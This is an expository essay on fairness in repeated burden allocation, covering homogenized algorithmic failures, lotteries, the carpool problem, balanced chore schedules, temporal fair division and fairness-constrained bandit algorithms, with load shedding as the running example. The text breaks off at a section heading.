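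Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure how far failures fall on the same people. They divide the observed share of people whom all $k$ decision-makers fail by the share one would expect if the failures were independent:

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ fail the person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Pr(\text{decision-maker } i \text{ fails the person})}.$$

Suppose 10,000 people apply to the same three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the errors are independent, all three employers reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of applicants, or about 10 people. If the errors are identical, all three reject the same 10%, or 1,000 people. That is 100 times as many, although each employer makes 1,000 errors in both cases. The same calculation works for a single utility that cuts off 10% of homes on each of three evenings.

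The ratio measures how alike the failures are, not how many people they affect. If each employer rejects half of all applicants and they all make identical decisions, the ratio is only 4, even though half the applicants are rejected by every employer.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data makes models' failures more alike, using German credit records, US census data and law school records. They trained models for different tasks either on the same people's records or on separate random samples of the same size. The census models, for example, predicted whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. Sharing data generally increased the number of people whom every model got wrong, while each model's error rate stayed almost the same. There were exceptions, and the gap narrowed as the samples grew. Failures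 clustered more on individuals than on racial groups, so a check of group averages could miss the people who fared worst.

Sharing a large pre-trained model had less consistent effects. On celebrity photos, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared one, the opposite of what the team expected. In both the image and text tests, failures were more alike when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top than when they retrained the whole model. These errors occurred in benchmark tasks, so they show how such a pattern could arise but are weak evidence of how many real applicants it affects.

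Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an algorithm that excludes the same people across a whole sector needs a justification, because work, credit and education shape what people can do with their lives. One employer with an odd selection rule, they argue, does not wrong the applicants it turns away. To remedy sector-wide exclusion, they suggest choosing at random among several models of similar accuracy, so that one model's mistakes don't always fall on the same people. Hedden and Raghavan report that Creel has since based the argument on Scanlon's contractualism, arguing that the people a system excludes could reasonably reject it if an easily adopted alternative would reduce exclusion rather than move it to others.

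Jain and colleagues simulated a partial lottery with places for a quarter of the applicants. They gave half the places to the highest scorers and drew lots for the rest among the next-highest group. This lowered the expected quality of the selection by about 2%. With more than two decision-makers, the share of people whom all of them rejected fell by more than 20%.

Jain and colleagues also used records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland to simulate choosing whom to help, based on predictions of who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Selecting the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3% of the time on average, and drawing lots for half the places lowered this by only 0.8%. The drop was small because the predictions gave little information about people near the cut-off. Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries everywhere. In a criminal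 trial, for instance, each defendant has a right to a judgement on the facts and is not competing with other defendants for a limited number of acquittals.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. If the firms share a random ranking, a given candidate is left out in 2 of 6 possible cases. If each firm has its own random ranking, that candidate is left out in 12 of 36, which is also one third. Using different algorithms changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. The point applies directly to load shedding, where one district must lose power each evening however the utility chooses. It applies less to prediction errors, because a second lender's good judgement can reduce the number of creditworthy people who get no loan.

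They also doubt that a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless every year, because a decent algorithm considers new qualifications and recent performance. Separate algorithms can also exclude the same person repeatedly. If one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, then B gets no job, and B still gets none if both firms reverse their rankings. Someone who receives a good usually needs it less next time, so an allocator that gives priority to need would tend to spread goods by itself.

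That defence works less well for a utility whose costs depend on the layout of the grid. A district cannot change its distance from the substation, so the program keeps making the same choice for the reason that Hedden and Raghavan consider implausible in hiring.

### Reasons for unequal totals

Greater need is the clearest reason to depart from equal turns. Someone who depends on a ventilator has a stronger claim to power, and on Broome's account they should get a larger share of it. But an exemption moves the burden to others. If a district with a hospital is never cut off, the other two districts each lose power on 150 evenings instead of 100, and the hospital's healthy neighbours are spared even though they have no greater need. Where the grid allows it, exempting only the hospital or the patient's home reduces this problem.

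Responsibility for the shortage can matter too. Temkin holds that deserved inequalities are not bad, so a household that wastes power despite repeated warnings might have little complaint about an extra power cut. But a district's high consumption is poor evidence of fault, because its homes may be badly insulated or rely on electric heating. Cutting power to the whole district would also affect careful households along with wasteful ones. Even real fault would hardly justify a cut that endangers someone's life.

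Temkin also sees nothing unfair in a sacrifice that people make freely, as parents do for their children. Consent can therefore justify unequal totals, provided that people could have refused without hardship. They should also be able to change their minds later, so that someone who volunteers for 300 cuts can withdraw after 50. Cass cites the philosopher Paul Bou-Habib's view that people do not live autonomously if an early choice binds them whatever they later think of it.

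Compensation looks promising in the three-district example. Moving from rotation to concentration leaves the first district 2,000 units worse off and the others 2,300 better off in total. The others could pay the first district 2,000 and still be 300 better off, though the arrangement is fair only if they actually pay. This calculation assumes that the three-hundredth hour does no more harm than the first, and money may not make up for a loss of safety or basic freedom. Payment schemes, which combine compensation with consent, at least let people decide for themselves whether the payment is enough.

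When past burdens were unequal, someone has to decide when counting should begin. If the first district bore all 300 cuts last year, equal turns from now on would preserve the gap. To close it, the other two districts would have to take every cut for the next 600 evenings, and those cuts would also affect people who moved there last week. Closing only part of the gap, or helping the households that lost the most, would put less of the burden on newcomers.

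Earlier burdens can also make later ones more likely. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) discusses this as "patterned inequality", in which decisions based on predicted success favour people whom earlier decisions already helped. Power cuts could have a similar effect. If outages drive businesses out of a district, the estimated cost of the next outage there falls, and a cost-minimising program becomes more likely to choose that district again.

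Whole-life equality would count income, health and safety as well as hours without electricity. A poor district might then deserve fewer power cuts than a rich one even if neither had lost power before. A utility is badly placed to correct all these inequalities and would need intrusive data to try. It can more easily avoid making them worse, for instance by refusing to treat a low willingness to pay as evidence that an outage does little harm.

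## Rules for taking turns and how closely they equalise

The simplest rule for keeping everyone's total equal is a fixed order, which computer scientists call round robin. If ten people bear the burden in a repeating sequence, each has borne it ten times after 100 rounds. Along the way, no two totals differ by more than one, and nobody is more than 0.9 of a turn away from their fair share.

A fresh lottery each round gives the same average but a much wider spread. Over 100 rounds with ten people, each person can expect 10 turns, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 3$. The unluckiest will typically bear about 15 and the luckiest 5 or 6. After 10,000 rounds, the unluckiest person is likely to be about 46 turns above their fair share of 1,000, which is a larger gap in turns than after 100 rounds but a smaller percentage of the fair share. Gupta, Krishnaswamy and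 colleagues (2020), in *Online Carpooling using Expander Decompositions*, put the worst deviation under random choice at up to about $\sqrt{T \log n}$ for $n$ people and $T$ rounds.

The allocator can easily correct the lottery by leaving out the names it has already drawn until everyone has had a turn. The order stays random, but no two people's totals differ by more than one.

### When the group changes

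A fixed order equalises turns less well when different people are eligible in different rounds. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla share rides to work and drive in that order, skipping anyone who is absent. Ann comes every day, Bob on odd days and Carla on even days. Ann drives on day 1. Bob is next, but he is absent on day 2, so Carla drives. The turn returns to Ann on day 3, and the pattern repeats. After 100 days, Ann and Carla have each driven 50 times and Bob has never driven.

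Ronald Fagin and John Williams studied this problem in 1983, and it has been known as the carpool problem ever since. Each day some members of a group turn up, and one of them must drive. Ajtai, Aspnes and colleagues (1997), in *Fairness in Scheduling*, explain Fagin and Williams's definition of a fair share by imagining a hired driver who charges the same price every day. The people who ride that day would split the price equally, so each of $d$ riders owes $1/d$ of a ride. If $S_t$ is the group on day $t$, person $i$'s fair share after $T$ days is

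$$F_i(T) = \sum_{t \le T,\; i \in S_t} \frac{1}{|S_t|}.$$

After the 100 days, Ann's fair share is 50 drives, and Bob's and Carla's are 25 each. Bob is 25 drives below his fair share, and Carla is 25 above hers. People owe nothing for days they stay at home. Naor (2004), in *On Fairness in the Carpool Problem*, shows that this definition of a fair share is the only one that meets a certain list of fairness requirements. The fair share also equals the Shapley value of a related game, a standard way of dividing a joint cost according to what each member adds to it.

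Fagin and Williams proposed a greedy rule: of the people present, the one furthest below their fair share drives. The allocator needs to store only one number per person, the deviation. When two people share a ride, the driver's deviation rises by ½ and the passenger's falls by ½. Here is the rule over six rounds, with ties going to whoever comes first in the alphabet:

| Round | Present | Driver | Ann's deviation afterwards | Bob's | Carla's |
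|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, Bob | Ann | +½ | −½ | 0 |
| 2 | Ann, Carla | Carla | 0 | −½ | +½ |
| 3 | Ann, Bob | Bob | −½ | 0 | +½ |
| 4 | Bob, Carla | Bob | −½ | +½ | 0 |
| 5 | Ann, Carla | Ann | 0 | +½ | −½ |
| 6 | Bob, Carla | Carla | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each person has come four times and driven twice. Bob drives in both rounds 3 and 4 because Carla is further above her share when they meet. With the attendance pattern for which the fixed order failed, the greedy rule settles into a four-day cycle in which Ann drives twice and the others once each, which exactly matches their fair shares.

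The greedy rule also makes it harder to dodge a turn. Under the fixed order, a person who stays at home on the day they are due to drive misses their turn, and someone else drives. If they do this under the greedy rule, their deviation doesn't change until they next turn up. Deviations work like debts within the group, although members can't sell them as they could in a credit scheme.

### How unequal greedy can become

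In the worst case, an adversary chooses which two people turn up each day, after seeing who drove on every earlier day. Few real groups face such an adversary, but a guarantee that holds against one holds for any pattern of attendance.

A person's balance is the number of times they have driven minus the number of times they have been a passenger. When people always ride in pairs, this balance is twice the deviation. If the two people who turn up have balances that differ by $g$, the greedy rule changes the sum of everyone's squared balances by $2 - 2g$. The sum therefore rises by 2 when the two are tied and never rises otherwise. After $T$ rounds it is at most $2T$, so no balance can be larger than $\sqrt{2T}$, which is about 1,414 for a million rounds.

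This bound is too pessimistic because it allows one person to account for the whole sum. Under greedy, someone with a balance of 4 drives only if the other person's balance is at least 4. The adversary must therefore get two people to 4 before anyone can reach 5, and getting each of them to 4 requires a partner with a balance of at least 3. *The Cube-Root Phenomenon in Online Carpooling* (Bansal, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a proof. If somebody reaches a balance of $D$, then earlier about $D/2$ people had an average balance of at least $D/2$. The squares of their balances add up to at least about $D^3/8$, and the sum over everyone is at most $2T$, so $D$ can grow only as fast as the cube root of $T$. The exact bound is $4T^{1/3}$, or 400 for a million rounds. A balance also never exceeds $n$, the number of people, so greedy's worst deviation grows as the smaller of $T^{1/3}$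 and $n$.

No deterministic rule can improve on this rate. Ajtai and colleagues showed in the 1990s that the adversary can always force deviations this large by choosing two people who are tied. Whichever of them drives, the sum of the squared balances rises by 2. With eleven people, the adversary runs out of ties after 55 rounds, when the balances are −5, −4 and so on up to 5, and their squares add up to 110. The largest deviation is then 5 half-drives, or 2.5 drives, and under greedy it can never get larger when eleven people ride in pairs. For riding groups of any size, Ajtai and colleagues prove a limit of $(n-1)/2$, or 5 drives for eleven people.

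A lottery has no such limit, so the greedy rule's advantage over it grows with the number of rounds. The greedy rule also does much better under ordinary attendance than when an adversary chooses who attends. If every pair is equally likely to turn up, its expected worst deviation grows as $\log \log n$, which barely rises for groups of realistic size.

### Randomness, networks and advance planning

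The adversary can exploit ties only if it knows who is tied. If the rule makes some choices at random and attendance is fixed in advance, the adversary loses track of who is tied. Assuming fixed attendance is often realistic, since who needs a lift rarely depends on the rule's earlier random choices. Lei (2026), in *Online Carpooling Against an Oblivious Adversary*, proved that a randomised rule can then keep the worst balance to about $(\log T)^{1/3}$ with high probability, again matching a known lower bound.

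Lei's rule sets the odds in each round using the probabilities of all the balances that could have arisen so far, not only the actual ones. These odds keep the distribution of balances no more spread out than a particular bell curve. When two people's balances differ by more than 27, the one who is behind must drive. In the proof, the number of ways to reach a large balance $D$ grows roughly as the exponential of $D^2$, but the probability of each shrinks as the exponential of $-D^3$, so balances quickly become very unlikely as $D$ grows.

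The result matters more for theory than for a car pool. Lei proves that suitable odds exist but gives no fast way to compute them, and whether one exists is an open question. The constants are also so large that, for any realistic number of rounds, the result guarantees only that balances stay below 300. This improves on greedy's worst case only in groups of more than about 600 people. Faster randomised rules exist, but their bound on balances is slightly weaker and grows as $\sqrt{\log T}$.

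Another simple rule is for each pair of people to alternate, independently of other pairs. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Fairness in Carpooling*, the worst deviation is then $(n-1)/2$. With eleven people, this happens if Ann drives first with each of the other ten, so she drives ten times when her fair share is five. Choosing carefully who goes first in each pair halves the worst deviation to 2.5, the same as under the greedy rule, but the allocator has to track 55 pairs instead of 11 people.

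Alternation in pairs does better when people share with only a few others. *Carpooling in Social Networks* (Fiat, Karlin and colleagues) studies groups in which only neighbours ride together. Suppose 1,000 people live along a road and each shares only with the people next door. Pairwise alternation keeps everyone within half a drive of their fair share, while under the greedy rule the worst attendance pattern puts someone 250 drives away from theirs. The greedy rule compares only the two people present, so someone can be far above their share if everyone at their end of the road is too. However, Bansal and colleagues' bound implies that a 250-drive deviation would take at least about two million rounds to develop.

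Much of the remaining unfairness comes from not knowing who will turn up. Gupta and colleagues note that if all the pairs are known in advance, an allocator can get everyone's final total to within half a drive of their fair share. Each ride can be drawn as a line between two people, and some of these lines form closed loops. If each person in a loop drives the next, everyone in it drives once and rides once. Removing the loops leaves only open chains, in which only the people at the ends can be off by half a drive.

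It is harder to keep deviations small throughout with groups of any size. Fiat and colleagues state that nobody need be more than one drive from their fair share if attendance is known, and they cite an algorithm by Robert Tijdeman for a related problem. But Mneimneh and Farhat wrote in 2015 that people had wrongly thought this algorithm solved the version of the carpool problem in which final deviations must be below 1. Their own method solves that version, but allows deviations of up to the order of $n^2$ before the end.

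### Burdens of different sizes

If each round has one burden of varying size, the allocator can add up sizes instead of counting turns. Bansal and colleagues' proof covers this case, with deviations measured in units of the largest burden. But the allocator has to know each burden's size, and systems that are still learning the sizes sometimes use quotas instead.

Often each round has several burdens and everyone has to take one. Suppose four people share four daily chores, which they all rank from 1 (lightest) to 4 (heaviest). A schedule in which everyone does each chore exactly once in four days is a Latin square, a grid in which each entry appears once in every row and once in every column. Many such schedules exist, and they differ in how fair they are before the four days are over.

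| Person | Plain rotation, days 1 to 4 | Balanced order, days 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| C | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| D | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 1, 3, 2 |

After two days of plain rotation, A has done the two lightest chores and C has done the two heaviest. In the balanced order, everyone has by then done one chore from the lighter half and one from the heavier half.

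*Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations* (Adams and Segal-Halevi, 2026) defines two versions of this kind of balance. A schedule for $n$ people is top-balanced if, after $t$ days, everyone has had at least one of the $\lceil n/t \rceil$ lightest chores. Such a schedule exists for every number of people, but top-balance does not restrict the rest of each person's chores. Full balance requires that after $t$ days, for every $j$ up to $t$, everyone has had at least $j$ chores from the $\lceil jn/t \rceil$ lightest. The right-hand column of the table meets this condition.

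Fully balanced schedules exist for up to 11 people, but not for 12. The proof for 12 is short:

- After two days, everyone must have had a chore from the lighter six. There are only twelve such places in two days, so everyone has had exactly one.
- After three days, everyone must have had one of the lightest four. There are again exactly twelve places, so the person who does chore 4 on day 3 has not yet had any of the lightest three.
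- After four days, everyone must have had one of the lightest three and at least two of the lightest six. The six people who had heavy chores on day 3 therefore all need one of the lightest six on day 4, and so does the person who did chore 4 on day 3. That makes seven people for six places.

Adams and Segal-Halevi show that no fully balanced schedule exists for more than 61 people. The limits in their abstract are for a slightly weaker condition, which allows a chore one place heavier whenever $jn/t$ is a whole number. This condition can be met for up to 12 people, but not for more than 108. A schedule that meets it still keeps everyone's burden fair to within one chore after every day, in a sense defined below. It is an open question whether a looser condition, which allows two chores' worth of slack, can be met for every number of people.

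These schedules use only the ranking of the chores, so nobody has to say how much worse one chore is than another. If the group agrees on numbers, a running-total rule is simpler. Each day, the person who has done the most so far gets the lightest chore, the next person gets the second lightest, and so on. Suppose the four chores take 1, 2, 3 and 10 hours. After day 1, the totals are 1, 2, 3 and 10. After day 2, they are 11, 5, 5 and 11, and after day 4 they are between 15 and 18. The gap between any two people never exceeds 9 hours, the difference between the heaviest and lightest chores. A Latin square would give everyone exactly 16 hours after four days, but the running-total rule still works when chores change from day to day.

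In load shedding, the combined demand of the households that keep their power must also fit within the available supply, so designing the rota becomes a packing problem known as $k$-times bin packing.

### What can hold after every round

So far, everyone has agreed on how bad each burden is. When people disagree, equal totals have no single meaning, and researchers ask instead whether each person is content by their own estimates. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's burdens. Since this is usually impossible with burdens that can't be split, a common substitute is envy-freeness up to one item: any envy must disappear if the person ignores the worst burden on their own list. If $c_i$ gives the cost of burdens in person $i$'s estimate and $A_i$ is person $i$'s list, then for every other person $j$,

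$$c_i(A_i) - \max_{b \in A_i} c_i(b) \;\le\; c_i(A_j).$$

Proportionality up to one item is easier to meet. It compares a person's list, minus its worst burden, with an equal share of everything allocated so far, rather than with anyone else's list. For desirable items, the envy test instead requires that a person not envy another's list once one item is removed from it, and the proportionality test requires that they have at least an equal share once one more item is added to their own list.

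*Temporal Fair Division* is about which of these conditions a planner can guarantee after every round. The planner knows all the items, their order and everyone's estimates in advance, but cannot take an item back after assigning it.

| After every round | Desirable items | Burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional up to one item | Always possible | Always possible |
| Envy-free up to one item, two people | Always possible | Always possible |
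| Envy-free up to one item, three or more people | Sometimes impossible, but an approximation always exists | Sometimes impossible, and so is every approximation |

Burdens and benefits differ most in the last row. For desirable items, there is always a way to give each person a list worth at least $1/(n-1)$ of anyone else's after removing the best item from the other person's list. No such fraction exists for burdens. In some cases with only nine burdens and three people, every schedule at some point leaves someone with a far heavier load than another person's, by their own estimate, even after ignoring their own worst burden. However, the burdens in these cases differ extremely in size, with each level many times heavier than the one below, so we can infer little from them about burdens of similar size.

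The method for proportionality gives each burden to someone who, by their own estimate, has so far borne no more than an equal share. Ignoring a person's latest burden therefore always brings them back to an equal share or less. When everyone agrees on how heavy each burden is, giving each one to the person with the lowest total does this automatically, because the lowest total cannot be above the average. When they disagree, the planner has to work backwards from the last burden, which requires knowing the whole sequence. Adams and Segal-Halevi report that when estimates differ and future burdens are unknown, the number of burdens that must be ignored grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

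Fairness after every round can make the final result less equal. Suppose three people face 300 burdens of one hour each, followed by one burden of 150 hours. If the burdens are shared fairly throughout, each person has borne about 100 hours when the long burden arrives, and whoever gets it ends with 250. A planner who cared only about the final totals would have split the short burdens between two people and given the long one to the third, so that each bore 150 hours. According to *Temporal Fair Division*, nobody in a group of $n$ people ever needs to bear more than $2 - 1/n$ times the largest individual burden under the most even split. This example reaches that limit, since 250 is 5/3 of 150.

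Stricter conditions cannot always be met, even for two people who value every item the same way. One requires a person's envy to disappear whichever single item they ignore, even the smallest. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Structured Constraints* (Choi and Li, 2026) gives an example with only three desirable items, and the same reasoning works for burdens. If the first two power cuts last an hour each, two districts must take one each. If the third lasts ten hours, the district that gets it will still envy the other after ignoring its one-hour cut.

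Repeating the same burdens every day helps equalise them by the end of each full cycle. However, Adams and Segal-Halevi cite a result that, for three or more people, no method that uses only the ranking can guarantee envy-freeness up to one item after every day, even if everyone ranks the burdens the same way. Flexible timing helps somewhat, since a manager who can move a shift to later in the month has more room to be fair than one who must fill it today. For desirable items that arrive in identical batches, *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling* (Choi and Li, 2026) shows that the guarantee becomes possible if the planner may delay items by about $n/2$ rounds.

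Exact equality can also be wasteful. Igarashi and colleagues construct cases in which every envy-free schedule could be improved for someone without hurting anyone else. Suppose three people each do a small chore and a big chore once over three days. The small chore is a burden of 1 unit for each of them. The big one is 3 units for A and B but only 1 for C. If A gives the big chore to C and takes C's small one, A's burden falls from 4 to 2 and C's stays at 2. B is no worse off but now envies A, so the group has to choose between reducing A's burden and avoiding envy. A weaker goal, proportionality, avoids this conflict when the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of people. Some schedule then leaves everyone at least as well off as a proportional share would, with no such improvement left to make.

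### Equal totals that come in clusters

Totals can stay close together even when individual turns are unevenly spaced. If the allocator reshuffles the order of ten people each time all of them have had a turn, one person can bear the burden twice in a row while another waits 18 rounds between turns.

Under the strictest standard, which *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* calls perfect alternation, each of $n$ people has exactly one turn in every run of $n$ consecutive rounds. Both ABABABAB and ABBAABBA give A and B four turns each, but only the first meets this standard. The paper's main measure takes the average number of rounds a person waits between turns, including the waits before the first turn and after the last, and compares it with the ideal of $n - 1$. The first sequence scores 1 and the second about 0.78.

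For longer sequences, this measure can miss even extreme clustering. If A takes the first 50 turns and B the next 50, A has 49 waits of zero rounds and one of 50. A's average wait is exactly 1, the ideal for two people, and so is B's. The schedule therefore scores perfectly on both spacing and equal totals. The average wait mostly reflects how many turns a person had, so it adds little once totals are equal.

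Measures calculated over short windows detect the problem. One, also described in the paper, moves a window of $n$ rounds along the sequence and credits only people who have exactly one turn in it. ABABABAB scores 1 and ABBAABBA scores 0.57. The schedule with two blocks of 50 scores 0.01, because only one of its 99 windows includes both people.

The paper also shows how misleading totals can be. In a simulated game, two to ten programs competed in each round for a prize that was worth most to a program that reached it alone. With five programs that learned from experience, rewards were almost equal, at 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfectly equal. Yet their combined score for turn-taking was only 0.09, compared with 0.46 for programs that moved at random. The score was low partly because some rounds had no sole winner, so it does not measure only clustering.

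For burdens, the shortest gap between a person's turns may be more useful than any of these scores, since it shows whether they had time to recover. If everyone is eligible in every round and all burdens are equal, spacing turns well does not make the totals less equal. Under these conditions, a running-total rule that gives tied turns to the person who bore the burden longest ago reproduces the fixed order exactly.

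When burdens differ in size, good spacing and balance can conflict. Adams and Segal-Halevi considered requiring top balance in every run of consecutive days, not only in runs that begin on day 1, but no schedule for 12 people can do this. The person who does the fourth-lightest chore on day 3 is still owed one of the three lightest on day 4. That person then has light chores two days in a row, so someone else has heavy chores two days in a row.

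## Systems that learn whom to choose

The turn-taking rules described so far work best when the allocator has an accurate estimate of each burden. Often it can get that estimate only by imposing the burden. A utility might learn how much an outage harms a district from the losses residents report afterwards, but it gets no such information about the districts that kept their power.

Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In each round, a bandit algorithm picks one of several options, called arms, and receives only that arm's result. It has to balance exploration (trying arms it has little data on) against exploitation (picking the arm that looks best so far).

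### A bandit algorithm step by step

Suppose an hour without power costs three districts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The cost varies from evening to evening, and the utility doesn't know the averages. A standard algorithm called UCB1, adapted here from rewards to costs, works like this:

1. Cut off each district once and record the cost.
2. On each later evening $t$, take each district's average recorded cost and subtract a margin of $\sqrt{2 \ln t / n}$, where $n$ is the number of times that district has lost power.
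3. Cut off the district with the lowest result, then update its average.

The margin allows for error in the average. Here is how the districts might stand after 100 evenings:

| District | Cuts so far | Average cost | Margin | Average minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 0.3 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Second | 25 | 0.5 | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| Third | 15 | 0.6 | 0.78 | −0.18 |

The algorithm now picks the third district. Its average cost is the highest, but 15 cuts are weak evidence and the true cost might be much lower. If the average stays at 0.6, the margin will shrink enough after four more cuts for the algorithm to pick the second district next.

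As the algorithm learns, it concentrates the cuts on the first district, which in the long run bears almost all of them. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard proof. An arm that is worse than the best one by $\Delta$ is unlikely to be picked again once the algorithm has tried it about $8 \ln T/\Delta^2$ times in $T$ rounds, because twice its confidence margin is then smaller than $\Delta$. Over a million evenings, this comes to at most about 2,800 cuts for the second district and 1,200 for the third, which leaves the first with about 99.6% of the total. Over 300 evenings, the algorithm's estimates would still be uncertain, and it would spread the cuts more widely, with roughly 200, 60 and 40 for the three districts.

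Researchers usually judge these algorithms by their regret, the value lost compared with always making the best permitted choice. In this example, each cut to the second district adds 0.2 to the regret and each cut to the third adds 0.3. Strict rotation therefore adds 0.5 every three evenings for as long as it runs, which by this standard is a failure to learn, while UCB1's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of evenings.

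### Minimum and maximum shares

One remedy is to guarantee each arm a share of the picks. Li, Liu and Ji (2019), in *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints*, required the algorithm to pick each arm $i$ in at least a fraction $r_i$ of rounds in the long run. Patil and colleagues made the requirement stricter. If $N_i(t)$ is the number of times the algorithm has picked arm $i$ by round $t$, then after every round

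$$N_i(t) \ge \lfloor r_i t \rfloor.$$

Both papers treat being picked as a benefit. Their arms represent advertisers who want their ads shown, crowdworkers who want tasks, and wireless devices waiting to transmit. Most of the literature makes the same assumption, as Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signed Exposure*, a study of unwanted contact from AI agents.

For burdens, people need a maximum share instead. The same methods can provide one if the utility chooses which two districts keep their power, because limiting a district to 40% of the cuts is the same as guaranteeing it power on 60% of the evenings. Li and colleagues' algorithm can make this choice because it can pick several arms per round.

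Requiring every district to take a minimum share of the cuts also limits how much any one district can take, but the average cost is higher than with a direct limit. If each of the three districts must take at least 25% of the cuts, none can take more than 50%, and the lowest possible average cost is 0.425 per evening. With a direct limit of 50%, the first two districts can split the cuts at an average cost of 0.40, and the third never loses power.

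*Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) guarantees each person a minimum reward rather than a minimum number of picks. For burdens, the equivalent would be a limit on the total harm to each person, which would account for an hour without power harming some people more than others.

### Tracking the deficit

Li and colleagues enforce their minimum shares with a "virtual queue", a number for each arm that works like a debt. It rises by $r_i$ every round and falls by 1 when the algorithm picks the arm, but never below zero:

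$$Q_i(t) = \max\{0,\; Q_i(t-1) + r_i - d_i(t-1)\},$$

where $d_i(t-1)$ is 1 if the algorithm picked arm $i$ in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then picks the arms with the highest $Q_i(t) + \eta\,\bar\mu_i(t)$. Here $\bar\mu_i(t)$ is an optimistic estimate of the arm's reward, much as in UCB1, and $\eta$ sets how much reward counts against debt.

For a maximum share $u_i$, the number instead tracks how far a district is over its limit. It rises by $1-u_i$ when the district loses power and falls by $u_i$ when it doesn't. The utility picks the district with the lowest score, which is this excess plus $\eta$ times the estimated cost. Suppose the utility already knows the costs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, each district's limit is 50%, and $\eta = 1$. The first district loses power on the first evening, which raises its score from 0.3 to 0.8. The second district now has the lowest score,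 at 0.5, so it loses power on the second evening. After that, the two alternate.

With $\eta = 1000$, the starting scores are 300, 500 and 600. The first district's score rises by only 0.5 with each cut, so it loses power for about 400 evenings in a row before the second district's first cut. The long-run shares are still 50% each, but over a single year the limit would have no effect.

Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm's average regret per round, compared with the best policy that meets the required shares, is at most $N/(2\eta)$ for $N$ arms, plus a learning term that shrinks towards zero over time. A large $\eta$ therefore lowers the bound on regret, but the algorithm takes longer to meet the shares. They simulated three arms with two picks per round for 20,000 rounds. An algorithm that ignored the required shares picked the least rewarding arm in 40% of rounds, below its minimum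 of 50%. Their algorithm met all the minimums by the end for every $\eta$ from 1 to 1,000. At 1,000, however, the least rewarding arm was still below its minimum after 10,000 rounds. A value of 100 brought the regret close to zero without such a long delay.

### Guarantees in every round

Patil and colleagues avoid the delay by putting quotas first. If any arm is behind its quota by more than a set tolerance, their algorithm picks the arm that is furthest behind. Otherwise, an ordinary learning algorithm such as UCB1 chooses. With $k$ arms, each quota must be below $1/k$, so an arm's deficit grows by less than $1/k$ per round. An arm therefore takes more than $k$ rounds to fall a whole turn behind, and the algorithm will have picked it by then.

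The forced picks also serve as exploration. Once the quotas alone provide enough trials of every arm, the algorithm loses only a fixed amount compared with the best policy that meets the quotas, however long it runs.

Compared with always picking the best arm, though, the loss keeps growing. In one of Patil and colleagues' simulations, the best of ten arms yielded 0.8 per round and the others yielded 0.02 to 0.10 less. Each arm was guaranteed 5% of a million rounds. These quotas alone reduced the total reward by about 27,000 units, or 3.4% of the 800,000 that the best arm would have yielded. A higher tolerance reduced the loss, which fell sharply past a threshold. But by their formula, this threshold is about 39,000 turns, and a tolerance that large cancels most of each arm's 50,000 guaranteed turns.

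If every district is eligible in every round, a maximum share is even simpler to enforce. District $i$'s limit after $t$ evenings is $u_i t$, rounded up, and on evening $t$ the algorithm chooses only among districts that can take another cut without exceeding their limits. If the shares add up to at least 1, the limits add up to at least $t$. Only $t-1$ cuts have happened before evening $t$, so at least one district has room. With three districts and maximum shares of one third each, this gives strict rotation, and the algorithm decides only the order within each set of three evenings. However, if a storm makes the only district with room ineligible, the utility has to break another district's limit.

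### Choosing by merit

With loans and college places in mind, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) proposed a different idea of fairness in *Fairness in Learning*, in which an algorithm must never give a worse arm a higher chance of being chosen than a better one. Until the algorithm has strong evidence that one applicant group is better than another, it must give both the same chance.

Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each arm. It gives equal chances to all arms whose ranges overlap with the leader's, directly or through a chain of other arms. Once a gap opens, it drops the arms below the gap for good.

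This caution slows learning. Joseph and colleagues show that with $k$ arms, a fair algorithm may need around $k^3$ rounds before it does much better than choosing at random, while an ordinary one needs around $k$. In their hardest cases, neighbouring arms differ by so little that telling them apart takes about $k^2$ trials of each, and the fair algorithm has to try all $k$ arms equally often in the meantime.

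If a utility used this rule for power cuts, a district where a cut costs more could never have a higher chance of being cut off than one where it costs less. In the three-district example, with a 5% allowance for error, the utility would draw lots for about 3,000 evenings, or eight years, and then cut off the first district every time. The rule protects people from being singled out on weak evidence, but it allows the whole burden to fall on one district once the evidence is strong.

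Choosing in proportion to merit keeps every arm in use. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (Sood, Jain and Gujar, 2024) sets each arm's chance at its merit divided by the total merit of all arms. If a district's "merit" for a power cut is 1 minus its average cost, the three chances are 44%, 31% and 25%. The merit function is difficult to choose, because a steeper one would put more of the burden on the first district. "Merit" is an odd word here, since a low average cost doesn't make a district deserve outages.

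### When people's condition changes

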